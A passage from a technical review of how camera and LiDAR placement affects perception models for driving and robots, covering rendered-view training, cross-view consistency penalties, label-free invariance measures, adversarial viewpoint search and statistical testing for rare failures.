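| PETR | 0.436 | 0.149 | 0.351 |
| StreamPETR | 0.527 | 0.173 | 0.448 |
| BEVDet | 0.419 | 0.294 | 0.295 |
| BEVFormer-S | 0.566 | 0.488 | 0.506 |
| BEVFormer | 0.611 | 0.508 | 0.521 |

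Rendering cut the average gap to the oracle by 58 per cent, from 0.185 to 0.078, and the average increase in position error from 0.34 m to 0.09 m. DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR recovered 70 to 82 per cent of their losses, while BEVDet recovered almost nothing.

A control experiment suggests why BEVDet did not benefit. The researchers also rendered the SUV's own views, trained the detectors on those and tested them on the simulator's images from the same positions. BEVDet fell from 0.442 to 0.246, although the viewpoint had not changed. When both training and test images were rendered, it scored 0.383. It therefore seems to lose so much from the difference between rendered and original images that this cancels what it gains from the right viewpoint. The other five detectors lost only 0.039 to 0.056 in the same control. Even that is much of what the two versions of BEVFormer could have gained,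 since they had lost only 0.078 and 0.103 from the change of vehicle.

The choice of detector mattered at least as much as training on rendered views. BEVFormer trained only on SUV images scored higher than DETR3D, PETR, StreamPETR and BEVDet trained on rendered views. Embacher and colleagues attribute this to BEVFormer's fixed grid of map cells. The advantage probably depends on both vehicles having the same lenses, as they did here, because BEVFormer failed to transfer from nuScenes to Waymo, where the lenses differ.

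The target vehicle was known in advance, so the study shows only that rendering can adapt a dataset to one particular rig. It does not show whether a detector trained on many rendered rigs would work on a rig outside that set, and the researchers suggest this question for future work.

### Six rigs and a fixed amount of data

In the 14-rig benchmark, BEVFusion trained on a mixture of six rigs scored 38 to 71 per cent below the oracles on three unfamiliar rigs. The six training rigs had 45 cameras in total, mounted on SUVs, sports cars and a fire engine. Bader and colleagues took a different slice of the driving data from each rig, and the slices added up to the amount of data that one rig provides.

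Training on a mixture of rigs led to smaller average losses on other rigs than training on a single rig did, and the losses varied less. But the mixture did not beat the best single-rig transfers, so a manufacturer that could pick a well-matched source rig might do better with that rig alone.

The three new rigs mainly add new combinations of camera position, direction and lens. Their cameras have fields of view from 65° to 120°, the same range as the training rigs, so lenses missing from the training rigs do not adequately explain these losses. The largest loss was on a sports car, although two of the six training rigs were on sports cars.

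The fixed amount of data may explain part of the loss. If the slices were equal, each rig contributed at most about 13 of the 80 scenes, which is very little for learning what a bus or a child looks like from its cameras. Each oracle was trained entirely on data from the rig it was tested on. Training on six full datasets might have produced a much better detector, but Bader and colleagues report no run with more data.

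More data from the same six rigs would not fix everything, however, because the network would see more scenes but still have only six rigs from which to learn how images depend on the rig. *CoIn3D* addresses that shortage directly by synthesising views from random rigs, as described earlier. Klinghoffer and colleagues also kept the total amount of data fixed when they mixed views, and their network still did well on unfamiliar positions, so a fixed total does not always prevent transfer. Their task was easier, though, because it used one camera instead of a whole rig and required a coarse map instead of individual 3D boxes. Training once on six times the data, and once on the original amount spread over many more rigs, would separate the two explanations.

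### Penalising disagreement between views

Ordinary training on many camera positions gives the network no signal that two images show the same scene. Consistency training provides this signal by penalizing differences between the network's outputs for the two images, as described earlier.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, from August 2026, applies this to the robot policy π0.5. The policy starts from random numbers and turns them into movements in small steps, each along a direction, called a velocity, that the network predicts. Let v₀ and v₁ be the velocities it predicts from the two views, and u the correct velocity, which is the same for both. The training loss is

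½ (|v₀ − u|² + |v₁ − u|²) + λ |v₀ − v₁|²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Now write m for the mean of the two predictions and d for half their difference, so that v₀ = m + d and v₁ = m − d. The cross terms cancel, and the loss becomes

|m − u|² + (1 + 4λ) |d|².

Both predictions have the same target, so disagreement between the views raises the loss even when λ is zero. The penalty increases the loss from disagreement, by a factor of about 2.8 in the paper's implementation, but it adds no information about the right movement and would change nothing for a network that already fitted both views perfectly.

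The researchers made 338,575 pairs by resetting a simulator to recorded states and rendering each state from the original camera and a moved one. They tested the policy on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus, with the wrist camera masked. Training on the original camera alone gave a success rate of 16.8 per cent. Training on the pairs without the penalty gave 79.8 per cent, and adding the penalty gave 87.2 per cent. The varied views account for most of the improvement. The penalty's 7.4-point gain appeared in all three training runs, and success with the original camera did not fall.

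The method depends on matching states correctly. When the penalty compared views of different states, success fell sharply to 25.8 per cent, because the penalty pushed the network to make the same movement in different situations. This requirement limits where the method can be used, since recording matched views on a real robot takes synchronised cameras, and most existing robot datasets have only one usable view of each moment.

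### Why the penalty is on movements

The researchers tried three designs that worked on the policy's internal features before settling on one that makes its output movements agree across camera positions. The first gave the policy extra features from a 3D reconstruction network, which stay stable when the camera moves. Success under camera changes was 15.3 per cent, no better than without them, and the result was similar when the features came from the wrong image, so the policy was apparently ignoring them. The second used the stable features to correct the movements through an adjustable gate. Training left the gate almost closed, and forcing it open ruined performance even with the original camera. The third forced visual information through a narrow channel and reached 67.4 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for ordinary training on the same data.

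In each case the policy could, or seemed able to, choose movements from the image without using the stable features. It can't avoid a penalty on the movements in this way, because that penalty applies to what the robot will do. The researchers do not claim that feature-level methods cannot work. Their first two designs supplied stable features but did not directly penalise feature differences between views, so the results provide little evidence about whether such a penalty would work.

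In the second August 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues, largely the same researchers, applied the idea to a world action model. They applied the penalty only to the movements, the robot's predicted joint state and an estimate of how well the task is going. They left out the predicted camera image for the reason explained earlier.

### Results at held-out viewpoints

The success rates above come from test cameras drawn from the same range as the training cameras. To test other positions, Huang and colleagues left certain ranges out of training. For example, they trained on camera movements of up to 62° around the scene, except those between 20° and 30°, then tested on the omitted range and on movements from 62° to 75°. They trained two models on the same 583,648 pairs, one with the penalty and one without.

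| Camera change in the test | Relation to training range | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° to 30° around the scene | Between | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| 62° to 75° around the scene | Beyond | 63.8% | 76.0% |
| 1.28 to 1.42 times the distance | Between | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| 1.75 to 2 times the distance | Beyond | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| 15° higher | Beyond | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| Turned on the spot by 4° or 6° | Between | 92.6% | 91.6% |
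| Turned on the spot by 8° or 10° | Beyond | 88.6% | 88.0% |

The penalty helped beyond the training range whenever the camera's position changed. It had no clear effect at positions between the trained ones, where success was already high, or when the camera only turned. In a second training run, the gains were 15.5 points for the large movement around the scene, 4.4 for distance and 4.8 for elevation. But in the gap between 20° and 30°, the model with the penalty did 4.3 points worse, and this time the difference was larger than chance in the choice of test tasks would explain.

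Huang and colleagues argue that a rule linking two views of one state should carry over to new cameras better than exposure to many views alone. The results are consistent with that, but no term in the loss involves a camera outside the training set, so the gain depends on how the network happens to generalise. The elevation results show that this is unreliable. In the earlier paper, π0.5 was trained on pairs with an 8° change of elevation and tested at 15°, as the world action model was. The penalty made the policy worse on this test in both training runs. Restricting the range of training pairs also somewhat reduced that policy's success with the original camera.

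*Cross-View Action Consistency* also reports the only tests of the two methods on a real robot. The policies learned to put a battery into a box, close a laptop and take headphones off a stand, from 70 demonstrations per task recorded by three synchronised cameras. From the training positions, the policies succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts without the penalty and 79 with it. From three new positions, they succeeded in 48 without it and 67 with it. The largest gain, from 11 to 20 successes in 30 attempts, came with a higher camera angled more steeply downward, even though elevation was the weak point in simulation.

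The improved policy still had 12 fewer successes in 90 attempts when the camera moved. Most of its remaining failures were with the headphones, where it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts. The new views hid part of the thin headband just when the gripper had to align with it.

### Imitating new LiDAR arrangements

Unlike a camera, a LiDAR measures distance directly, so software can convert each point exactly to the ego frame if the extrinsics are correct. Moving the LiDAR still changes which surfaces it hits and how densely the points cover them. Several LiDARs on one car produce overlapping scans unlike any in a single-sensor dataset.

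Uecker and Zöllner (2024), in *From One to the Power of Many*, imitated these two effects without simulating new sensor positions. Their network assigns a class, such as road or vehicle, to every point. One augmentation deletes all points within a random pyramid-shaped region, as an obstacle or a limited field of view would. The other copies the whole scan, shifts the copy by up to 1 m horizontally, rotates it by up to 0.05° and adds it to the original. The resulting scan is twice as dense and resembles the combined output of two slightly misaligned sensors.

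The network was trained in CARLA with one LiDAR at the centre of the roof and tested with one to four LiDARs at the corners. The score is the mean IoU over 19 classes.

| Training | Roof centre | One corner | Two corners | Three corners | Four corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentations | 76.1% | 67.8% | 56.6% | 45.4% | 38.4% |
| With deleted regions | 75.8% | 75.9% | 60.3% | 46.4% | 40.3% |
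| With shifted copies | 74.9% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 73.9% | 72.5% |
| With both | 74.9% | 74.5% | 75.3% | 74.1% | 72.5% |

Each augmentation mainly corrected for the effect it imitates. Deleting regions was enough for a single sensor at a corner, where the view is partly blocked, but did almost nothing for four sensors. The shifted copies solved most of the density problem, even though a shift of 1 m puts points where there is no surface. The network remained weak on changes that neither augmentation imitates. It scored 29.1 per cent with both augmentations and 19.7 per cent without them when tested on a single sensor with 16 scan lines instead of the 64 used in training.

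### Measuring invariance without labels

Uecker and Zöllner also wanted to predict accuracy on a new sensor arrangement without paying for labels. Their measure compares the network's internal features for the same place seen by two arrangements. It matches each point of the new scan to the nearest point of a reference scan, within 1 m, and takes the feature vectors f and f′ that the network computes for the pair. It subtracts the reference scan's mean μ from each feature, divides by its standard deviation σ, and averages the cosine similarity over all N pairs:

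NFS = (1/N) Σ cos( (f − μ)/σ , (f′ − μ)/σ ).

The normalisation matters because, without it, a large constant in every feature would make all vectors look alike. In simulations across many networks and arrangements, the normalised similarity was closely related to the share of original accuracy that a network kept. A straight-line fit gave R² = 0.916, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The researchers also tested the networks on scans from a real research car with four LiDARs. The networks had trained on SemanticKITTI, a labelled dataset from a different car with one LiDAR. The similarity between the networks' outputs for one sensor's scans and for the combined scans of all four was 63.8 per cent with standard training and 80.2 per cent with both augmentations. Example images also looked better with the augmentations. The research car's scans had no labels, so the test could not measure accuracy.

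High similarity also cannot establish accuracy by itself. A network that mistakes a kerb for road in both arrangements can have perfectly similar features there. In simulation, the network had trained on the reference arrangement and its accuracy there was known, but on the real car the reference sensor was also unfamiliar to it. The measure also skips points with no neighbour within 1 m, including surfaces visible only in the new arrangement. It is therefore better for detecting problems than for approving a new rig.

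Uecker and Zöllner propose using the measure as a training penalty so that networks learn similar features for different arrangements. The robot experiments suggest some caution, because stable features helped little when the policy could ignore them.

### Between and beyond the training positions

All these methods minimise the network's average error over the training camera positions. For positions c₁ to cₙ, the loss is (1/n) Σ L(cᵢ), where L(cᵢ) is the error at position cᵢ. A low average loss allows large errors at a few of these positions and places no limit on the error at other positions. Limiting the error between two training positions also requires knowing how fast the network's output can change as the camera moves, and neither varied views nor a consistency penalty controls that rate everywhere.

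Sampling camera positions more densely narrows the gaps between them but soon becomes impractical. One camera's extrinsics are six numbers, so five values of each give 15,625 combinations. Six cameras that can move independently have 36 numbers, which give about 10²⁵ combinations at five values each. Training therefore covers a small fraction of the possible rigs, and the network must generalise to the rest. It often does, so average scores can improve a lot while failures can remain at particular positions.

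Combined camera changes are a particular risk. When Huang and colleagues moved the camera far around the scene and raised it at the same time, the penalty lowered success on tasks that involve picking up different objects by 40.4 points. No single change had an effect nearly as bad. Average success across all four groups of tasks did not clearly change, because gains on the other three offset the loss.

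## How do rare failures escape testing, and which tests find them?

A model can fail at particular camera positions and still pass a large test. Suppose it fails on 1 of every 100,000 frames (single camera images), and a tester draws frames independently. The probability that 10,000 test frames contain no failure is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90,

so about nine in ten such tests would report a perfect result. Yet at ten frames a second, a car processes 100,000 frames in less than three hours. If 10,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, they would produce about 3,600 of these failures daily. Many would do no harm, because the next frame corrects the error, but some might not be so brief.

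To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs n tests without a failure, where (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05. That is about 3/p tests, or 300,000 for a rate of 1 in 100,000. If one test fails, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

Testing camera positions systematically takes no less computation. Ten values for each of the six extrinsics make a million poses for one camera and one scene. A neural renderer that produces 2.4 images a second, the speed of one described below, would need almost five days to render them.

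Even a grid of this kind can miss failures that fall between its steps. Klinghoffer and colleagues turned their camera in steps of 4°. If a model fails only within a band 0.2° wide, and the band is equally likely to lie anywhere, the sweep has a 0.2/4, or 5 per cent, chance of testing an angle inside it. Steps of 0.2° would find the band, but they would require 20 times as many tests for one angle and 8,000 times as many for a grid over all three.

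### Why ordinary test results hide such failures

A narrow failure barely changes an average score. If a detector scores 0.900 at every camera position except for a band covering 0.5% of the range, where it scores zero, its average is 0.8955. Kumar and colleagues' three training runs of GUP Net differed by about three percentage points at the original height because of the random seed alone, so nobody would notice a drop of about half a point. Reporting the score at the worst position as well as the average helps, but the score at each position is also an average over many objects.

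A failure may also occur only when a particular camera position coincides with a particular scene. For example, a pedestrian's head may line up with the top of a wall only from a certain camera height in a certain street. Suppose a failure occurs whenever one of the susceptible 1 per cent of positions coincides with one of the susceptible 1 per cent of scenes. A team that tests 100 scenes from the usual position, then 100 positions in one scene, has only about a 1.3 per cent chance of seeing it.

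If the team uses its 10,000 tests to try 100 positions in each of 100 scenes, it has a 40 per cent chance of finding the failure. Drawing a new position and a new scene for every test raises the chance to 63 per cent with the same number of images, because the tests cover many more positions and scenes.

Vehicles of the same model have their cameras in nearly the same places, so they tend to share failures caused by camera position. Suppose half a per cent of plausible mounting positions cause some dangerous failure. If 100,000 vehicles had independently chosen positions, about 500 would be affected. If they all share one position, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that none is affected and a 0.5 per cent chance that all are. The expected number is the same, but in the second case a whole fleet can misread the same junction in the same way. The fleet's driving record is also weak evidence of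 how the next model will perform, because its cameras will be in different places.

Frames from the same drive are correlated. The standard correction for grouped samples divides the number of frames by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of frames in each drive and ρ is the correlation between them. If 300,000 frames come from 1,000 drives of 300 frames each, and ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 9,700 independent frames. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 3,200, instead of the 1 in 100,000 it would be if all the frames were independent.

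### Failures inside the training range

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for failures at camera positions within the range a network had trained on, rather than at unfamiliar positions, where failures are unsurprising. They rendered about half a million images of 3D models from 11 categories, drawing the lighting and the camera's position, aim, roll and field of view at random from fixed ranges. The test images came from the same ranges.

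Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified image and draws several sets of camera parameters close to the original ones. It renders an image from each set and runs the network on each image. If the network classifies them all correctly, the method keeps the sets for which the network gave the correct category the lowest probability, shifts the next draws towards them and repeats. It stops at the first error or after 15 rounds. The table gives results for objects that were not in the training data, with the camera change shown as a percentage of the parameters' full range.

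| Network | Accuracy on random images | Starting images with an error nearby | Average camera change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 70% | 71% | 1.83% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 70% | 58% | 1.79% |
| Anti-aliased network | 74% | 45% | 2.32% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 72% | 53% | 2.22% |
| ViT | 59% | 85% | 1.34% |
| DeiT | 64% | 85% | 1.27% |
| DeiT, distilled | 65% | 86% | 1.22% |

The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are designed to be less sensitive to sideways shifts of the image. The search still found a nearby error for about half of their correct answers. This is expected, because a moving camera changes the image in ways that no shift can reproduce.

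These errors were not rare, however. The networks misclassified 26 to 41 per cent of random images, and the three least accurate networks were also the easiest to mislead. The search also showed that errors lie close to correct answers, though how close is harder to say. The camera was between 0.5 and 8 units from the object, so if the full range is 16 units wide, 1.83 per cent of it is about 0.3 units. That is a small move for a camera 8 units away, but a large one at 0.5 units. Each test also used only 20 starting images, although Madan and colleagues averaged over ten repetitions.

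A simpler experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem of rare failures. The researchers trained networks to tell which of two separate regions a point came from, in spaces with 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. The networks classified more than 99 per cent of random test points correctly, yet the search found an error near almost every one of them unless the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the data needed almost a hundredfold. With 500 dimensions, 10 million training points were not enough.

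Even with enough data, the outcome depended on chance. When the researchers retrained a network that had resisted the search, using the same points but a different random starting state, the search succeeded 99 per cent of the time. These points are much simpler than images, but the result is a reason to repeat a search whenever engineers retrain a model, even if the data and the ordinary test score stay the same.

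Later work found similar sensitivity in much larger networks. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows that shifting a picture by a single pixel can change the answers of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two widely used image networks. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, studied nine such networks on two collections of objects. One contains 8,200 household objects, each rendered from 72 directions 5° apart. For each view v, they calculated

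instability(v) = average distance between the features at v and at neighbouring views,

and called the 3 per cent of views with the highest values unstable. That share is fixed by definition, so it does not measure how common failures are.

Some of these views are difficult for any observer, such as an edge-on view of a painting, which shows nothing of the picture. The researchers call these views accidental, and they separated them from other unstable views by grouping similar features. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, had the right category among its first five guesses for 69 per cent of stable views, 43 per cent of the other unstable views and 3 per cent of accidental views. A test should not count every failure from an accidental view as a defect of the model, though engineers may still want to avoid a camera position that produces many accidental views.

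The sets of accidental views overlapped moderately across the nine networks, with an average overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sets of other unstable views overlapped by only 0.12. A list of bad camera positions for one network may therefore miss most of another's.

All these experiments examine object classification or object features, mostly against simple backgrounds. They show that small camera movements within a familiar range can cause errors, but not how often a six-camera driving network misses a pedestrian for this reason.

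### Comparing two views of one scene

A tester can find some errors without labels by comparing a model's outputs for two camera positions. The tester renders or records the same scene from positions c₀ and c, runs the model on both images, and converts the outputs to the ego frame. If an object visible to both cameras appears in only one output, or its two positions differ by more than a tolerance ε, at least one output is wrong.

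Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It checks a known relation between outputs instead of comparing each output with the truth. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) points out that a violation of the relation reveals an error even when nobody knows the correct output for either input. Here, outputs in the ego frame should be invariant, and outputs in the image should be equivariant.

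Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski (2024), in *NeRF-To-Real Tester*, built such a test for underwater and aerial robots. They recorded five underwater walls and three vehicles, added two public recordings of vehicles, and trained a neural radiance field on each scene, which took about 1.5 hours per scene. They then rendered images from every original camera position and from six changed ones. The changes combined shifts and turns, chosen to keep the main object in view.

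The test compares two rendered images, rather than a rendering with a photograph. It reports an inconsistency when a measure of the difference between the outputs exceeds a threshold of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The researchers applied it to four image classifiers and four programs that find distinctive points for navigation. In one case, a classifier called MobileNet labelled a vehicle as a trash can with 53 per cent confidence after the camera moved.

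For comparison, the researchers changed the brightness of real images or covered parts of them with noise or black patches. The camera changes produced a higher median number of inconsistencies on only two of the five measures, and did better on a third only at the strictest threshold. The two methods also imitate different faults, since a black patch resembles dirt on the lens and a new viewpoint resembles a moved camera.

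Paired tests miss errors that both views share. A detector that misses the same child from both camera positions passes. This matters especially for models trained to give matching answers. Huang and colleagues and *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* train on such pairs. Because their training partly optimises agreement between views, that agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy. Paired tests therefore also need some labelled scenes.

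In a simulator, the true positions of all objects are known, so the tester can check both answers directly. The paired test is most useful for real recordings, whose labels are expensive. A test car with a second camera can provide real pairs, but only for the positions where its cameras are mounted. Uecker and Zöllner's similarity measure also works without labels, but it compares features inside the network, which may change without affecting the output.

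The tester still has to choose which pairs to try. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find small sets of image changes that alter a model's answer. The search found more failures than random selection did, both in CLIP and in BLIP, another network that connects images with text.

### Searching for the worst camera position

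Adversarial viewpoint search applies the same idea directly to the camera. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, describe a camera position by six numbers, v, and look for a region of positions where an image classifier does badly. They maximise

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ H(p).

Here R(v) is the image rendered from v, f is the classifier, y is the correct category and L is the classification error. E is the average over positions drawn from a distribution p, and H(p) is the entropy of p, which increases as the positions spread out. The weight λ keeps the search from shrinking to a single point.

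A region of failures is preferable to a failure at a single point for two reasons. Nobody can place a real camera at an exact point, so a failure there might never occur. The renderer also makes small errors, which might cause a failure at a single position but are unlikely to do so throughout a region.

The search starts with a broad bell-shaped distribution of camera positions. At each step it draws 50 positions, renders the object from each and records the classification errors. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the positions with larger errors. After 100 steps, it has used 5,000 renderings of one object. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a model whose inner workings are secret.

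Dong and colleagues tested the method on 100 computer models of everyday objects, after training a neural radiance field on 100 images of each. The table gives the share of images the classifiers got wrong. "Best position" is the single position the search selected. The last two columns use the same position, the first for images of the neural reconstruction and the second for images of the original object.

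| Classifier and camera change | Random positions | Region found | Best position, reconstruction | Best position, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, translation | 38% | 55% | 67% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 52% | 84% | 96% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, both | 54% | 89% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16, translation | 26% | 43% | 59% | 32% |
| ViT-B/16, rotation | 46% | 79% | 91% | 85% |
| ViT-B/16, both | 48% | 82% | 92% | 88% |

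"Rotation" here means moving the camera around the object rather than turning it on the spot, because the range includes a full circle and the object stays in view. The translation rows are closer to remounting a camera. They show the smallest advantage over random positions and the largest drop when the original object replaces the reconstruction. For ViT-B/16, the error rate fell from 59 to 32 per cent, so nearly half of the apparent failures disappeared. The last column, labelled "real", apparently refers to renderings of the original objects rather than photographs, since the objects are computer models.

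The classifiers also got about 20 per cent of the ordinary views wrong, and random positions in the test range mislead them far more often. The experiment therefore shows that the search can concentrate on bad positions, but not that it can find a failure that occurs at only one position in 100,000. Dong and colleagues also found that positions found for one classifier often mislead others, but a good deal of overlap is likely when about half of all random positions cause errors.

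A classifier may fail in several separate regions, but a bell-shaped distribution has only one peak. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, therefore replaced the single distribution with a mixture of up to 15. With five, the search covered a much wider variety of positions than with one, at about the same success rate (91.6 per cent against 91.5 on ResNet-50).

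ViewFool's guided search seems to improve more on random search when the classifier is more robust. For ResNet-50, random search produced errors in 64.1 per cent of cases, and guided search raised that rate by a factor of only 1.4. For Swin-B, which is more robust, guided search raised the rate from 19.9 to 73.9 per cent, a factor of 3.7.

This pattern may not hold for very rare failures, because the search moves towards a failure only if the error grows as the camera approaches it. If the model is confident and correct everywhere except in a narrow band of camera positions with abrupt edges, the error can't guide the search, which then does little better than random sampling. The search can therefore miss failures that exist.

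The failures a search finds can be used as training examples. Ruan and colleagues alternated between searching for bad viewpoints and training the classifier on images from them. On adversarial viewpoints of objects held out from training, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 9.0 to 59.6 per cent. Training on random viewpoints raised it to only 33.5 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Madan and colleagues saw no improvement when they added 20,000 failures to 100,000 training points in their 100-dimensional experiment. Camera positions have only six dimensions, and bad viewpoints were similar for objects of the same category, so the network could learn more from each failure.

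The researchers also used their search to build ImageNet-V+, a test set of about 100,000 images from bad viewpoints. The best of 40 ordinary classifiers got 29.4 per cent of them right, and a ViT-B/16 trained with the new method got 75.5 per cent. That comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the test set seems to show the same 1,000 objects as the training data. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the work and adds a certified radius, a bound that covers every pose within it.

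For a driving model, engineers could replace the classification error with the error in a pedestrian's ego-frame position and limit the search to positions the camera might take. A search near the design position could find failures caused by a bent bracket, while a search across the camera positions on all planned vehicles could identify a vehicle model that should not use the network.

### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

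A search can find a failure without revealing how likely it is. Rare-event simulation estimates its probability by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for the imbalance. Let p(x) be the probability density of a condition x, such as a camera position and a scene, and q(x) the density from which the tester draws. The estimate from N draws is

failure probability ≈ (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

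where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This method is called importance sampling.

Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the tester knows that it occurs only under certain conditions, such as a camera tilted down by more than 2° at dusk, which have a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the tester draws half of all tests from these conditions, they are 500 times as common as in reality, so each failure found there counts as 1/500 of a failure. In 10,000 tests, the tester can expect 50 failures, which count as 0.1 after weighting. Dividing by 10,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, only about one in ten sets of 10,000 tests would contain a failure.

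In practice, nobody knows the dangerous conditions in advance, so adaptive methods start with ordinary draws, find those that came closest to failure and move q towards them. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, did this for a complete driving system that included neural networks for perception and control. On a simulated motorway, they estimated the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times as fast as with ordinary sampling. A similar gain would reduce 300,000 tests to between 15,000 and 150,000, which is still a large number. Their distribution described traffic behaviour, so the result does not show how well the method would work for camera positions.

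Rendering realistic sensor images for every test is another obstacle. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) avoids rendering by using perception error models, which imitate the mistakes a perception system makes on real data. The simulator then needs only the state of the traffic, and a safety score measures how close each run came to a violation. But an error model fitted to data from one camera position describes the mistakes made at that position, so engineers would need data from other positions to extend it.

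Importance sampling can also give a false sense of precision. Suppose the example has a second failure, also with a probability of 1 in 100,000, that occurs only outside the dangerous conditions. Only 5,000 tests cover those other conditions, so they miss this failure about 95 per cent of the time. The 50 known failures then produce an estimate that looks stable but is half the true value. The estimate also depends on p, and a manufacturer may know the distribution of camera angles much better for new cars than for cars with ten years of wear.

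### Ranking rigs by geometric distance

Before running any of these tests, a manufacturer with many vehicle models has to decide which rigs to test first. Bader and colleagues propose a distance between rigs, the Rig Contrastive Distance (RigCD), that needs only the calibration data. It starts by giving each pair of cameras, i on rig A and j on rig B, a cost

C_ij = λ_t |t_i − t_j| + λ_r d(r_i, r_j) + λ_f |f_i − f_j|,

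where t is a camera's position, r its orientation and f its field of view. The function d is the angle between two orientations. The method then pairs the cameras so that the total cost is as low as possible. If the rigs have N_A and N_B cameras, there are M pairs, where M is the smaller of the two numbers, and

RigCD(A, B) = α (1/M) Σ C_ij + (1 − α) |N_A − N_B| / max(N_A, N_B).

The sum covers the matched pairs, and the last term penalizes a difference in the number of cameras. For each detector, the researchers fitted the weights λ and α and an overall scale factor to the accuracy losses between the base rig and its modified copies in their 14-rig benchmark. They then ranked transfers between the other rigs by RigCD and compared this with the ranking by measured loss. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

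| Detector | λ_t | λ_r | λ_f | Rank correlation | Without translation | Without rotation | Without field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 2.43 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| BEVFusion | 2.18 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| PETR | 2.28 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Fast-BEV | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

For three detectors, the correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 are high enough to help with planning tests. Fast-BEV's correlation of 0.10 may reflect a failed fit more than unpredictable behaviour. All three of its weights are exactly 1, which suggests that the fitting procedure never changed them from their starting values. When the researchers fitted one set of weights to all four detectors, Fast-BEV's correlation rose to 0.59, while the others were between 0.68 and 0.74.

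Bader and colleagues' weights multiply quantities in different units, so the large values of λ_t do not support their conclusion that differences in camera position are the main cause of the losses. Positions are presumably in metres, while the paper's related formulas imply radians for orientation and degrees for field of view. Measuring positions in centimetres would reduce BEVDet's λ_t from 2.43 to 0.0243 without changing any prediction. In the original units, moving a camera by 0.5 m adds 1.2 to the weighted total for BEVDet, while widening its field of view from 65° to 90° adds 5.7.

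The last three columns of the table are a better guide because they show what happens when one weight is set to zero. Removing translation barely changes the ranking for BEVDet and BEVFusion, but removing the field of view cuts their correlations by more than half. The reverse is true for PETR, so the claim about translation holds only for that detector. These results apply only to predicting losses between these rigs, whose lenses differ a great deal. In a fleet with identical lenses, the field-of-view term would be zero for every pair of rigs and could not help rank them.

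RigCD also gives the same distance from A to B as from B to A, although the losses in the two directions can differ. The formula does not cover models trained on several rigs, and it ignores lens distortion. Most importantly, it ranks average losses, so two rigs can be close by this measure even when one has its camera in a narrow band of positions where the model misses pedestrians. A short distance is therefore no reason to skip the other tests.

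### What simulated tests leave open

Almost all of this evidence comes from rendered images, and a rendered image can cause a failure that a photograph would not. Weihl and colleagues compared real images with renderings from the same camera positions and found that the programs they tested gave different outputs for the two. The differences were generally smaller when the renderings were better. In a similar comparison by Embacher and colleagues, the BEVDet detector lost almost half its score. A tester can catch such false alarms by repeating the test with a real camera at the same position.

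A simulator can also miss real failures, which is harder to notice. A lower camera may pick up reflections from the bonnet, and one near the edge of the windscreen may look through more curved glass. If the simulator does not model these effects, searching it will not find the failures they cause. Weihl and colleagues found that neural reconstructions contained blurred patches and "ghost walls" in views that the original recording had not covered well. The images are therefore likely to be least reliable far from the recorded positions, where testers most need them. Each reconstruction also shows only one recorded scene, which leaves out most of the combinations of position and scene that can cause a rare failure.

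If training on failures found in renderings also improves a model's performance on real images, that is indirect evidence that the rendered failures resemble real ones. Ruan and colleagues' method improved ResNet-50 by about 50 percentage points on rendered adversarial viewpoints. On real videos of five kinds of object, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. Ordinary videos contain fewer extreme viewpoints, so there was less to gain, and these results don't show whether flaws in the renderings also limited the gains.

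The statistical bounds have the same limit, because 300,000 simulated tests without a failure bound the failure rate only in the simulator. To apply that bound to the road, testers need real images from a sample of camera positions chosen independently of the simulator's results. Checking only the positions where the network failed in simulation can't reveal failures that the simulator missed.

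## Can invariance to camera position be proved?

A proof can rule out failures in narrow ranges of camera position, which sampling and search may miss. Researchers have produced such proofs for small image classifiers and flat scenes, with camera movements of up to a few degrees or a metre. The published proofs are far from covering a detector that locates cars from six cameras.

### The three steps of a proof

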